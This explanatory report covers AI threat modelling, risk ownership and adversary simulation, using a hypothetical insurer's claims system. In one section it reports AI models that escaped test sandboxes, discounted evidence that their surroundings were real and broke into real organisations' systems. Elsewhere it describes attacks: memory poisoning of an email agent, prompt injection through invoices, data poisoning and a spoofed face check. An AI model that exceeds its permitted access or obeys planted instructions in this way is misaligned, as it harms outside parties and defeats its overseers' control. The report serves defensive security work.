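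The architect shouldn't accept these risks because they have no budget to cover the loss and aren't responsible for the queue. Deloitte takes the same view of the chief information security officer (CISO), who should help define the controls "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome".

Somebody also needs the authority to stop automatic payments. If an attacker took over the payment decision, each day spent arguing about who has that authority would expose up to 600 × £1,000 = £600,000.

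### What interviews and surveys have found

In 2020, few organisations had anyone who could take charge of a threat model for machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though at some of them one person held both roles. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. Only six were ready to assign staff to work on attacks against machine learning, and only five had a working knowledge of the subject. Many of the security analysts expected popular machine-learning toolkits to be secure already, because large companies had released them.

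*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a later survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), still found few who reported all the relevant knowledge. About 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning, but only 17.3% reported all three. The survey didn't cover who owned threat models, but its figures suggest that a team of machine-learning engineers would often struggle to draft one alone.

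One respondent's story shows why drafters also need people from the business. Staff who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. The insurer's adjusters are in a similar position, because their decisions become labels for a classifier that could replace some of them. An engineer looking at the archive might think of an intruder or a dishonest data scientist before considering the adjusters.

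More recent research offers weak support for involving security specialists. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with security education (p = 0.017) and security work experience (p = 0.035), where p is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance. A background in machine learning had no significant association with concern, although work experience in the field came close (p = 0.056).

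Those p-values come from six tests on the same 12 people. A common correction for multiple tests would require p below 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, and neither security result meets that threshold. Concern about security also doesn't show competence in it. The second part of the research tested training games with 15 students and did not examine ownership.

Surveys conflict on who leads AI security, and vendors paid for several of them. In a survey by Acuvity, which sells AI security, chief information officers led at 29% of enterprises, chief data officers at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and CISOs at 14.5%, according to Security Magazine. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reported that security teams led the protection of AI at 53% of organisations. That figure comes from an online survey of 300 IT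 and security professionals in summer 2025. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Both results could be roughly right. A security team can do most of the work even when the chief information officer formally leads it, and security professionals may notice their own contribution more than other people's.

ISACA (2026) asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error, a question closer to the fourth job. Among more than 3,400 professionals in audit, security, privacy and related fields, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the CISO. Another 20% didn't know. In the same poll, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident.

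ISACA has its own interest in the subject. It published the European results, from 681 people surveyed between 6 and 22 February 2026, alongside the launch of a new qualification, according to Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential*. Still, the large share of respondents who don't know is hard to dismiss, because audit and risk professionals ought to be among the first to find out.

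Clear ownership seems to go with confidence. Security Today (2026) reported on an April–May 2026 survey of 113 CISOs, in which 74% of the optimists said their organisation had clearly defined who owned AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to own the AI security budget (81% compared with half). This doesn't show that naming an owner prevents attacks. A well-run company might have both clear roles and optimistic executives, and controlling the budget may itself make a CISO more optimistic.

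The British government is a less self-interested source. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned IFF Research to conduct telephone interviews with 350 businesses that were using or considering AI, in January and February 2024. The resulting *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* found that 47% had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks and 14% had not considered cyber security for AI at all. Many of these businesses may therefore have had no threat model to own.

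These figures cover who leads AI security, who would be blamed and how people feel about it, but not who keeps threat models current or which arrangement leads to fewer successful attacks. The case for dividing the jobs therefore rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

### When another company made the model

The insurer trains its own fraud classifier but got its language model from a supplier. Google's *Risks*, part of its Secure AI Framework, divides the work between model creators, who train or develop models, and model consumers, who build products with them. For each of 15 risks, Google states which of the two can implement the relevant protections.

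| Who can reduce the risk | Risks |
|---|---|
| Creator only | Data poisoning, unauthorised training data, tampering with the model's source, excessive handling of user data |
| Creator and consumer | Model theft, tampering during deployment, prompt injection, evasion, disclosure of sensitive data, inference of sensitive facts about people |
| Consumer only | Denial of service, copying the model through queries, insecure connected software, insecure output, rogue actions |

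As a consumer of the language model, the insurer is responsible, alone or jointly, for 11 of the 15 risks. It is responsible for all 15 with the classifier, because it is both creator and consumer. If it tuned the language model on old claims, it would also become responsible for poisoning of that model, since Google says attackers can corrupt data during tuning. Google also expects every party to apply governance controls to every risk, so the insurer still needs to name an owner even where a supplier has duties.

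Buyers have often hoped to leave security to their providers. One of the organisations interviewed in 2020 rented its machine learning and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) found that companies relying heavily on outside services do some threat modelling, but only to check whether the provider's security features are sufficient. They leave responsibility for the remaining threats with the provider.

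Experts disagree about how far that is reasonable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One dissenter called this "wrong-headed" because no system can secure itself, and pointed out that even ordinary software vendors are difficult to hold responsible. The dissenter has a point in the insurer's case. A supplier can make its model harder to manipulate, but it can't know that a manipulated field would lead to a £950 payment with nobody watching the total.

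The buyer also can't find out everything about the model and its supplier. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see upstream decisions. The insurer can test how its language model responds to hostile invoices, but it can only assume that nobody poisoned the original training data, that the supplier's own software came from honest sources, and, if it rents the model, that the supplier handles claim documents as promised. Attackers have already exploited the second assumption elsewhere. Google cites an attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, in which an early-release version installed a component that ran a malicious program.

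Buyers would have to assume less if suppliers published their threat models. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that the benefits of doing so far outweigh the dangers. The published examples it cites include the threat model for SecureDrop, which journalists use to receive documents from anonymous sources. A supplier's threat model would show which attacks the supplier had considered and which it had left to customers, though it still wouldn't cover the insurer's payment rule.

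Under the government's voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, developers and system operators should each analyse threats to their systems and carry out due diligence on any external provider. One organisation may hold several roles. The insurer should record each assumption about its supplier in the threat model, with a named owner who asks the supplier about it again when the contract comes up for renewal. After a leak, the insurer may recover some money under the contract, but claimants whose injury details were exposed will still complain to the insurer.

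### What should reopen the threat model

The British code calls for regular reviews of the threat model, and Microsoft recommends frequent ones. Scheduled reviews help catch slow changes, but a quarterly review could come 12 weeks after somebody gave an agent access to the archive. The insurer therefore also needs a list of events that trigger an immediate review, with somebody responsible for reporting each one.

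| Event | What to check again | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Who could have influenced the new data, and whether the new classifier pays different claims | Data scientist |
| New data source | Who can write to it, and which model reads it | Data scientist |
| New tool or permission | What a hostile invoice could now make the model do | Engineering lead |
| Change in a business rule | How much an attacker could now take, and how soon anyone would notice | Claims manager |
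| New version of a bought-in model | Whether the assumptions about the supplier still hold | Whoever manages the contract |

Retraining belongs on the list because it changes how the classifier behaves and doesn't reliably undo an earlier attack. Google notes that a backdoor in a neural network's design, rather than in its training data, can survive a complete retraining.

But the insurer retrains every month. A two-hour meeting of seven people each time would take 168 person-hours a year, and they would soon stop concentrating. The data scientist could instead run the new classifier on last month's claims before release and call a meeting only if the results look wrong. Suppose the results fail if the number of automatic payments changes by more than 5%, or 600 claims. A poisoning attack that lets an extra 200 claims through would change the total by less than 2% and pass. The test should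 also compare payments garage by garage, where 200 extra claims would stand out.

Giving a model a new tool can make an attack the team has already recorded, such as a hostile instruction in an invoice, far more damaging. Google calls a model's unintended actions "rogue actions", whether accidental or malicious, and notes that the potential damage grows with the model's capabilities.

Companies are most likely to miss a change to a business rule. European guidance covers technical changes fairly well. ETSI, a European standards body, has published an AI security standard, EN 304 223. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* explains that organisations should treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures. Raising a payment limit is unlikely to look like a major update, since it may take a manager ten seconds on a settings page. The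 insurer could have that page enforce the limits of the manager's authority and notify the engineering lead of every change.

Seven developers in the small-company study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their existing work-tracking system before adopting threat modelling. These are first impressions, because the developers had read a report on the methods but had not applied them. Still, a reopened threat model is more likely to reach somebody who will deal with it if it appears as an ordinary task in that system.

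### Threat models drafted by language models

Software can now do much of the first job. ThreMoLIA, a research tool developed in Sweden with the telecoms company Ericsson, takes a description of the system and a data flow diagram. It retrieves relevant material from STRIDE, ATLAS and other lists, then uses language models to write the threats and check for invented ones. Commercial tools help with other steps. IriusRisk, for instance, sells one assistant that helps draw diagrams and another that answers questions inside the work-tracking program Jira.

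ThreMoLIA's own developers ran the most informative test so far. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two programs that other people had deliberately built with security flaws. One had seven known flaws, and the other, an imitation bank, had 63. They gave the designs, but not the lists of flaws, to ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older threat modelling tool. An expert then judged which flaws were covered by the threats each tool identified.

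ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The difference was greatest in the bank's AI customer-support feature, where ThreMoLIA found all ten flaws and Microsoft's tool found none. The best result for the bank combined the output of two prompts, which gave ThreMoLIA some advantage. But even with only a data flow diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool.

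Adamov and colleagues didn't count false alarms. They reasoned that any threat that fits a framework such as STRIDE is valid even if the program has no matching flaw, and they left precision for a later paper. A tool that listed every known threat would therefore score 100% on their measure, but the insurer's engineers would have to read the whole list. Reading 300 threats at two minutes each would take ten hours.

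*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models, in 52 configurations, on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. The eight included small models, so the result is a poor guide to the strongest models available in late 2026. *AegisShield* (2025) compared threats identified by a tool with those identified by experts on readability and similarity of wording, but a draft could do well on both measures and still omit an important attack.

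The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* raises a problem that better AI models may not solve. Judging a machine-written draft takes some skill in threat modelling, and these drafts tend to sound confident and bore their readers. The post's author, who advises IriusRisk, accepts that a machine draft may still be better than no threat model, or than one written by untrained people. Many companies are in one of those two situations, including many in the British survey.

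*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) quotes a developer, interviewed about AI coding assistants, who said the assistant "should know about these things better than me" and also said, "I'm not sure who's responsible." Someone who feels that way about code is unlikely to challenge a well-written list of threats, which could lead to a weak review.

The insurer could check its reviewers by deleting five known threats from a machine-generated draft before they review it. A reviewer who restores four of them has probably read the draft with the system in mind, but if none are restored, the reviewer has only approved it. The adjusters and the finance clerk should also see the draft, because the design documents the tool works from won't show that nobody looks at total payments until the end of the month.

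Even a complete and accurate draft would leave the last two jobs undone. Suppose the tool lists the missing daily total and recommends accepting the risk because such fraud is unlikely. If the engineering lead files the entry unchanged, the insurer has accepted a possible loss of £190,000 a month, but nobody who controls that money has made the decision. The finance director has to either sign off on the risk or pay for the cap.

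## What an adversary simulation exercise involves

The insurer's threat model now predicts that the claims manager will raise the payment limit when the queue gets long, and nobody can check that by reading code. In an adversary simulation exercise, people act as an attacker, on paper or against real systems, to find out whether the defences and the staff respond as the threat model assumes. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary on US government security, argues that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defences and response procedures will work together.

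Few organisations rehearse for attacks or failures involving AI. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) describes ISACA's September 2026 survey of more than 1,800 security professionals. Of their security teams, 87% used AI, but 64% had never run an exercise on an AI incident, 17% included AI incidents in broader exercises, and only 8% ran AI incident exercises regularly. In a separate ISACA poll, 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system.

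### Five kinds of exercise

Exercises differ mainly in how much of the situation is real.

| Form | What is real | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | The staff and their plans | Whether people know who decides what | Whether they would do what they say |
| Wargame on paper | The staff, and an opponent who adapts | How each side's moves change the other's | Whether the attacks work technically |
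| Red-team test of a product | The product, or a copy of it | Whether an attack works, and how often | Whether anyone would notice it |
| Threat-led penetration test | Live systems, and defenders who don't know about the test | Whether the organisation detects and stops a realistic attacker | The effect of attacks too harmful to try |
| Joint red–blue exercise | The systems, with attackers and defenders working openly together | Why a defence missed an attack | Whether defenders would have noticed unprompted |

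A tabletop exercise follows a script, whereas in a wargame somebody plays the attacker and can change plans. For example, if an insurer caps payments to each garage, the attacker can spread its claims over more garages. Walsh and colleagues ran a wargame about a drone. Security teams often call a joint exercise between attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) "purple teaming".

It makes sense to start with the cheapest form of exercise that could answer the question. If participants learn in a two-hour discussion that nobody knows who can stop automatic payments, the insurer doesn't need to pay testers for three months to find this out.

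### Planning a tabletop for the claims system

The insurer first chooses a loss from its threat model. The raised limit suits a tabletop exercise because it depends on what people decide, which a software test would not reveal.

Next it needs an attacker with a motive and the means. Suppose a gang buys 400 policies. It files one convincing false claim on each of 200 policies, and ten doubtful claims on each of the other 200 to create the 2,000-claim backlog. If the first monthly instalment on a policy is £60, the policies cost £24,000. The convincing claims, at £1,450 each to stay under the £1,500 limit, bring in £290,000. The gang needs no stolen logins and can find the limit by filing a few claims.

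The insurer's STRIDE table suggested limiting how many claims one policy can file in a week. If the limit were one, the gang would need 2,000 policies to create the backlog in a week, which would cost £120,000. The higher payment limit adds only £100,000 to its takings, so the flood would cost the gang more than it gained. The insurer should check whether the weekly claim limit has been built before it spends a morning rehearsing an attack that the limit would prevent.

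Suppose nobody has. The planner, in this case the security architect, writes a scenario that fits on one page.

> **The long queue**
>
> **Question:** Will staff investigate a sudden backlog before they raise the payment limit?
>
> **Attacker:** A fraud gang with 400 policies and no inside help
>
> **Players:** Claims manager, lead adjuster, fraud investigator, finance clerk, data scientist and engineering lead, with the finance director available by phone
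>
> **Rules:** Nobody touches a live system. Every call begins with the word "exercise". Managers will not use anything said in the room in staff appraisals.
>
> | Time | Working day in the story | Event | Who hears of it |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | 10:00 | 6 | 2,000 extra claims have joined the queue | Lead adjuster |
> | 10:25 | 8 | Sixty customers complain about delays | Claims manager |
> | 10:50 | 9 | A director suggests raising the limit to £1,500 | Claims manager |
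> | 11:15 | 13 | Three claimants, when phoned, can't describe their own cars | Fraud investigator |
> | 11:40 | 20 | Automatic payments are above the forecast | Finance clerk |

The architect also keeps a private sheet listing the hoped-for response at each point. On day 6, the lead adjuster might compare the new claims' garages, wording and policy dates. On day 9, the claims manager should refer the decision to the finance director, because a £500 increase is well above the £50 the manager may approve alone. On day 20, somebody should put the next night's retraining on hold.

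The players know only that the exercise concerns claims, because they would look for fraud from the first minute if the invitation mentioned it. One person who isn't playing should run the clock and release the events, and another non-player should write down who decided what and when.

The final event needs two versions because the players may or may not raise the limit. If they leave it at £1,000, the false claims will put payments about 3% above the forecast. If they raise it from day 11, automatic payments will also include about 100 genuine claims a day that adjusters would previously have handled. At an average of £1,250, these add £1.25 million over the last ten working days, or roughly 21% of the usual £6 million. The finance clerk would then have an innocent explanation for most of the excess, and £290,000 of fraud would be easy to miss. Raising the limit therefore also weakens the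 month-end check, an effect the threat model had not recorded.

### Scoring it and using the results

The architect should decide how to score the exercise before it starts, because almost any discussion can seem like a success afterwards. Detection and response need separate scores. In this story, once the limit has gone up, the gang files 20 convincing claims a day from day 11 to day 20, which costs the insurer 20 × £1,450 = £29,000 a day. Suppose the fraud investigator suspects the gang on day 13, but the claims manager and engineering lead argue about stopping payments until the end of day 16. The insurer has lost £87,000 by the end of day 13 and £174,000 by the time payments stop. Half the loss is therefore due to slow response, which a better fraud detector would not have prevented.

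A team could score perfectly by halting payments whenever the queue grows, but each day without payments would delay 600 claims that the system normally pays immediately. The insurer could therefore run a second, shorter session in which a hailstorm has caused the backlog. Players who halt payments in both sessions haven't shown that they can recognise an attack.

Each finding then goes into the threat model with an owner and a date. For example, the chief operating officer would own the finding that nobody could say who may halt payments, and the finance director would own the weakened month-end check. Once the owners have made the changes, the players repeat the part that went wrong.

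The tabletop result depends on the classifier scoring the gang's claims low, so the engineers also need to test that. They could run 50 invented claims through a copy of the system. If none got through, they could be about 95% confident that the true success rate was below 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. At 6%, 12 of the gang's 200 claims would still succeed, costing £17,400 at £1,450 each. The 6% estimate holds only if the invented claims resemble those a real gang would write.

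An insurer can adapt the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's template manual for financial-services tabletop exercises, which has spaces for the organisation's name and the date (CISA, 2024).

### CISA's exercises on AI incidents

CISA also ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, on 13 June 2024. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government and industry, led the exercise. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour session at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. The companies included Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, and the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense also participated.

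Its scenario, known as LightningChat, takes participants through a multistage incident in separate modules, so that they discuss one stage before moving to the next. Alston Privacy, a law firm's site, highlights a phishing campaign that uses AI and an attack in which an employee is tricked into downloading a malicious generative model into the company's systems. The second relates closely to the assumption in the insurer's threat model that nobody altered the language model before delivery.

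Participants told Axios (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024) that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack. The insurer's case suggests why. After an ordinary break-in, its engineers could restore a server from last week's backup. But if someone had been relabelling fraudulent claims as honest for six months, last week's classifier would also have learned from the bad records, and the engineers would need to find out when the tampering began.

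A second exercise brought in critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. They and the AI companies tested a draft playbook for working together on AI incidents (CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). This was a good use of a tabletop, because people trying to follow a draft soon find the instructions they can't carry out. CISA published the final version in January 2025 as a guide to voluntary information sharing.

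In *Thoughts*, a personal blog post, Lucas praised how CISA ran the first exercise but called "information sharing" too broad a problem. He wanted to know what each organisation lacks and what would give it a reason to share. For the insurer, a narrower question might be whether it is allowed to tell a competitor which garages appear on suspicious claims. An exercise could answer that with a yes or no, and a lawyer could work on it the next day.

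CISA's stated objectives were to explore, examine and assess how organisations respond and share information, so the exercises are better evidence of what a playbook should contain than of how well any company would cope. It is also unclear how central CISA will be to this work. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the White House had left CISA out of its new group, and that experts thought the group could therefore struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

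More recent government exercises have concentrated on AI as a weapon or a tool. In a July 2026 tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, members of Congress considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure, some of which used AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). An exercise in Tallinn, Estonia, introduced AI agents into training for offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Neither exercise is much help to an organisation whose own model is the target.

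### Attacking the product itself

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. Their first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. They recommend starting from a possible harm and working back to the attack, because testers who start from a favourite technique may produce findings that don't matter to anyone.

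The team also found that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics and usually try something simpler first, such as rewording a request or putting text in an image. In one of its cases, a model refused a harmful request typed as text but complied when the instructions appeared in a picture. The insurer's policyholders send photographs of their cars, so its testers should check whether writing on a photograph can influence the language model.

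Ordinary software flaws also remained important. In one case, an outdated video-processing component in an AI application gave an attacker a route to internal resources. A tester who examined only the model's answers would have missed this flaw.

The team uses PyRIT, a tool it has released publicly, to try many variations of an attack automatically. But Bullwinkel and colleagues think people remain essential for judging harm in an unfamiliar language or a specialised field. In one case, the testers looked at how a chatbot replied to someone in distress, and judging those replies takes more than a list of forbidden words. Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which runs the same questions on many models to compare their scores, whereas a red team looks for failures that no benchmark question covers yet.

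Their last lesson is that nobody ever finishes securing an AI system. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive. For example, a limit on claims per policy could make the gang's flood of claims cost more than it earns, though the flood would still be possible.

These lessons are an experienced team's conclusions about its own work. They don't include a comparison with products that nobody red-teamed, so they can't show how many incidents the testing prevented. The cases are still a useful source of things to try.

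Microsoft's red team extended the work to agents in April 2025, with a taxonomy of the ways they fail. It included a test on an email assistant that could store memories. The testers sent an email that planted a false instruction in the assistant's memory, and the assistant later acted on it in 40% of trials. When they told the assistant to check its memory before replying, it did so in more than 80%. Because a change that most designers would consider an improvement can make an attack more successful, the insurer should repeat its tests after changing a model's instructions as well as after replacing the model.

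### Threat-led tests on live systems

A red-team test on a copy of a system can't show whether the company's staff would notice the attack. Financial regulators address this with threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack live systems the way a specific, researched attacker would. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for tests in different countries.

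The EU has since made such tests compulsory for some financial firms. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, firms selected by the authorities must normally run one at least every three years. The central banks revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to match the act.

Scoping begins with what the business does. DORA requires each test to cover several or all of a firm's critical or important functions, meaning those whose disruption would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. The firm then identifies the systems, suppliers and processes that support those functions. CBEST similarly starts from "important business services". Under this approach, the insurer would start with "pay genuine claims" and then identify what supports it, including the form, both models, the adjusters' logins and the payment service.

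Under TIBER-EU, the test then has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** The firm appoints a small control team, agrees the scope with the authority and hires the testers.
2. **Testing.** A threat-intelligence provider researches who would attack this firm and how, and writes scenarios. The red team turns them into a plan and carries it out over at least 12 weeks.
3. **Closure.** The red team and the defenders write reports, go through the attack together in a purple-team exercise, and agree on repairs.

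CBEST divides the work into four phases, because it counts threat intelligence and penetration testing separately.

| Role | What they do | Who it might be at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | Runs the test in secret, manages its risks and can stop it | The chief operating officer, the architect and one other person |
| Threat-intelligence provider | Researches likely attackers | An outside firm that knows insurance fraud |
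| Red team | Carries out the attack | Specialist testers |
| Blue team | Defends the firm without knowing about the test | Everyone who normally watches for fraud and break-ins |
| Test manager | Checks for the authority that the test follows the rules | An official at the regulator |

Secrecy makes this form informative, since defenders who expected an attack would watch more closely. It also makes the control team essential, because only its members can tell the testers' activity from a real intrusion. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that the remaining weeks still test something. The report should record this help, or readers will think the testers got in unaided.

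DORA and the two frameworks set scope by business function and don't treat AI as a separate category. A model that helps decide which claims to pay is therefore in scope if paying claims is a critical function. Firms keep the detailed results confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell whether testers attacked a model or bypassed it. A red team that can reach the payment service with a stolen login has little reason to spend weeks attacking the model, unless the scenario requires it.

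Data poisoning is poorly suited to these tests. The insurer retrains once a month, so a 12-week attack would include only two or three retrainings. And if the attack worked, the testers would have damaged a classifier that makes decisions about real claimants. The control team could instead have the testers show only that they can add or change training records, which has to be done on the live system, and then have the data scientists measure the effect on a copy.

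The insurer is probably too small for regulators to select it for CBEST. It could still borrow the scoping rule for a cheaper exercise.

### An exercise needs its own threat model

A red team has permission to do what a criminal would do, so a mistake in planning can harm people outside the exercise. In 2026, this happened repeatedly in tests of AI models.

AI companies test whether their models could help with cyberattacks by giving them practice targets in an isolated environment. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped such an environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the review. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported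 that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the activity.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The same outside partner had built all four tests. In each, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment left access open. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

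In its July report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures in the models. By its September report, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Planners don't have to decide how to weigh these causes. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents, but planners can't rely on the participants to behave well if isolation fails.

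Isolation is also not enough by itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its own incident, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

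An exercise therefore needs answers to the same four questions as any other system. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to take several precautions:

- Check the isolation before every test. Partners should also have the model look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
- Confirm that the task is possible. A model that can't reach its target may go looking for another one.
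- State which targets and actions are allowed, and word the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network settings are wrong, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Watch the test while it runs. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor should end the test and alert a person.

Live monitoring matters because these tests can be long. The runs in the four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so a supervisor who read the record afterwards could have been more than a day late. The monitor also has to check what the participant does, not only how it explains its actions. Anthropic found that one of its newer after-the-fact monitors would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Human testers can also mislead a supervisor, especially when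 they believe what they are saying.

Participants also need a way to stop. In the January case, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A tester who thinks something is wrong should be able to end the exercise without first finding a solution or convincing others.

### Who can stop it

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on these incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but much of it would suit any exercise. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume.

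Federal agencies advise companies to write policies on when to shut a test down, and want senior executives involved in decisions to pause or restart (CyberScoop, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). They caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor tests. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, had told Congress that the leading companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors because the tests produce more data than people can read. A reasonable compromise is to let software stop a test immediately but require a person to approve the restart.

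The person in charge of a live exercise needs to be able to stop it quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's new safeguards for training, testing and release. According to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, monitoring now stops a training job automatically if the model reaches the internet, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a live exercise at the insurer went wrong and the person in charge needed an hour of phone calls to stop payments, the system could pay out up to £75,000 in that hour.

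The insurer's planned test with 50 invented claims is much less dangerous than a cybersecurity test of a powerful model, but it could still go wrong. Its threat model might fit in a short table.

| What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|
| A test claim causes a real payment | Disconnect the copy from the payment service, then check with a single £1 claim |
| A message or complaint reaches a real garage | Block outgoing mail, and make sure no real garage has the invented name |
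| Testers do more than the insurer intended | Have the chief operating officer sign a list of permitted systems and actions |
| Staff mistake a real attack for part of the test | Agree on a phrase that means "this is not an exercise" |
| Nobody can stop the test | Name a person in charge and a deputy, and time a trial stop before the start |
| Test claims remain in the archive | Label all 50, and count them out before the next retraining |

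The check on names comes from one of Anthropic's incidents, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The last precaution matters because the insurer would poison its own classifier if the data scientists left approved test claims in the archive.

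## Whether business-flow mapping is core security work or a supplement

Mapping the insurer's business flow would take time away from its exercises and from keeping its threat model current, because largely the same people would do all three. If mapping is core security work, the security architect shouldn't approve a system that pays claims until somebody has mapped what happens to its output. If it is a supplement, the team should map the business flow only if time remains after drawing the data flow diagram, checking the attack library and fixing the ordinary controls.

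The case for treating business-flow mapping as core security work depends on whether serious attacks pass through the business process without breaking any technical control, whether a good data flow diagram already captures that process, and whether the mapping is worth the effort.

### A fooled face check and false invoices

The gang that files 200 ordinary-looking claims breaks no technical control, but it is invented, and real cases can be harder to classify.

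ATLAS includes a case from Shanghai. According to MITRE, two people bought personal details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market, then used the details to register accounts in the local tax system. They turned the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking eyes, and used modified phones and a virtual camera app to feed the videos to the system's face check, which accepted them. This let them send invoices through the tax system in a shell company's name. A suspect quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* said that the phone's camera never started and the system received the prepared video instead.

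MITRE says that the pair fraudulently collected $77 million, and the claim also appears in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. The newspaper, however, reports that prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), which is the amount written on them. Sellers of false invoices may receive much less than face value, so it is doubtful that the pair collected $77 million.

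The face check failed in this case, so people who favour business-flow mapping can't cite it as one where every technical control worked. A team could have identified the attack as spoofing using STRIDE, or as evasion using ATLAS. But the harm also depended on what a newly registered company could do once the system had verified it. Limiting the invoices such a company could issue in its first months might have reduced the damage even after the face check failed.

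In a more recent ATLAS case, the red team at iProov, a biometrics firm, used face-swap tools and virtual camera software to pass a remote identity check in a test environment (SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025)). The test shows that an impostor could open an account, but it can't measure how much a bank would then lose, because that depends on what the bank lets a new customer borrow or transfer.

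### The drone wargame

A wargame from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, presented by Walsh and colleagues in March 2026, gives a clearer example of an attack through an operating rule. The target was a fictional swarm of drones watching the perimeter of a military base. One human operator tells an AI agent what they want, and the agent sends mission commands through a tool server to the drones' flight controls. A computer vision model searches the sensor data for people and objects, and the agent sends alerts to the operator.

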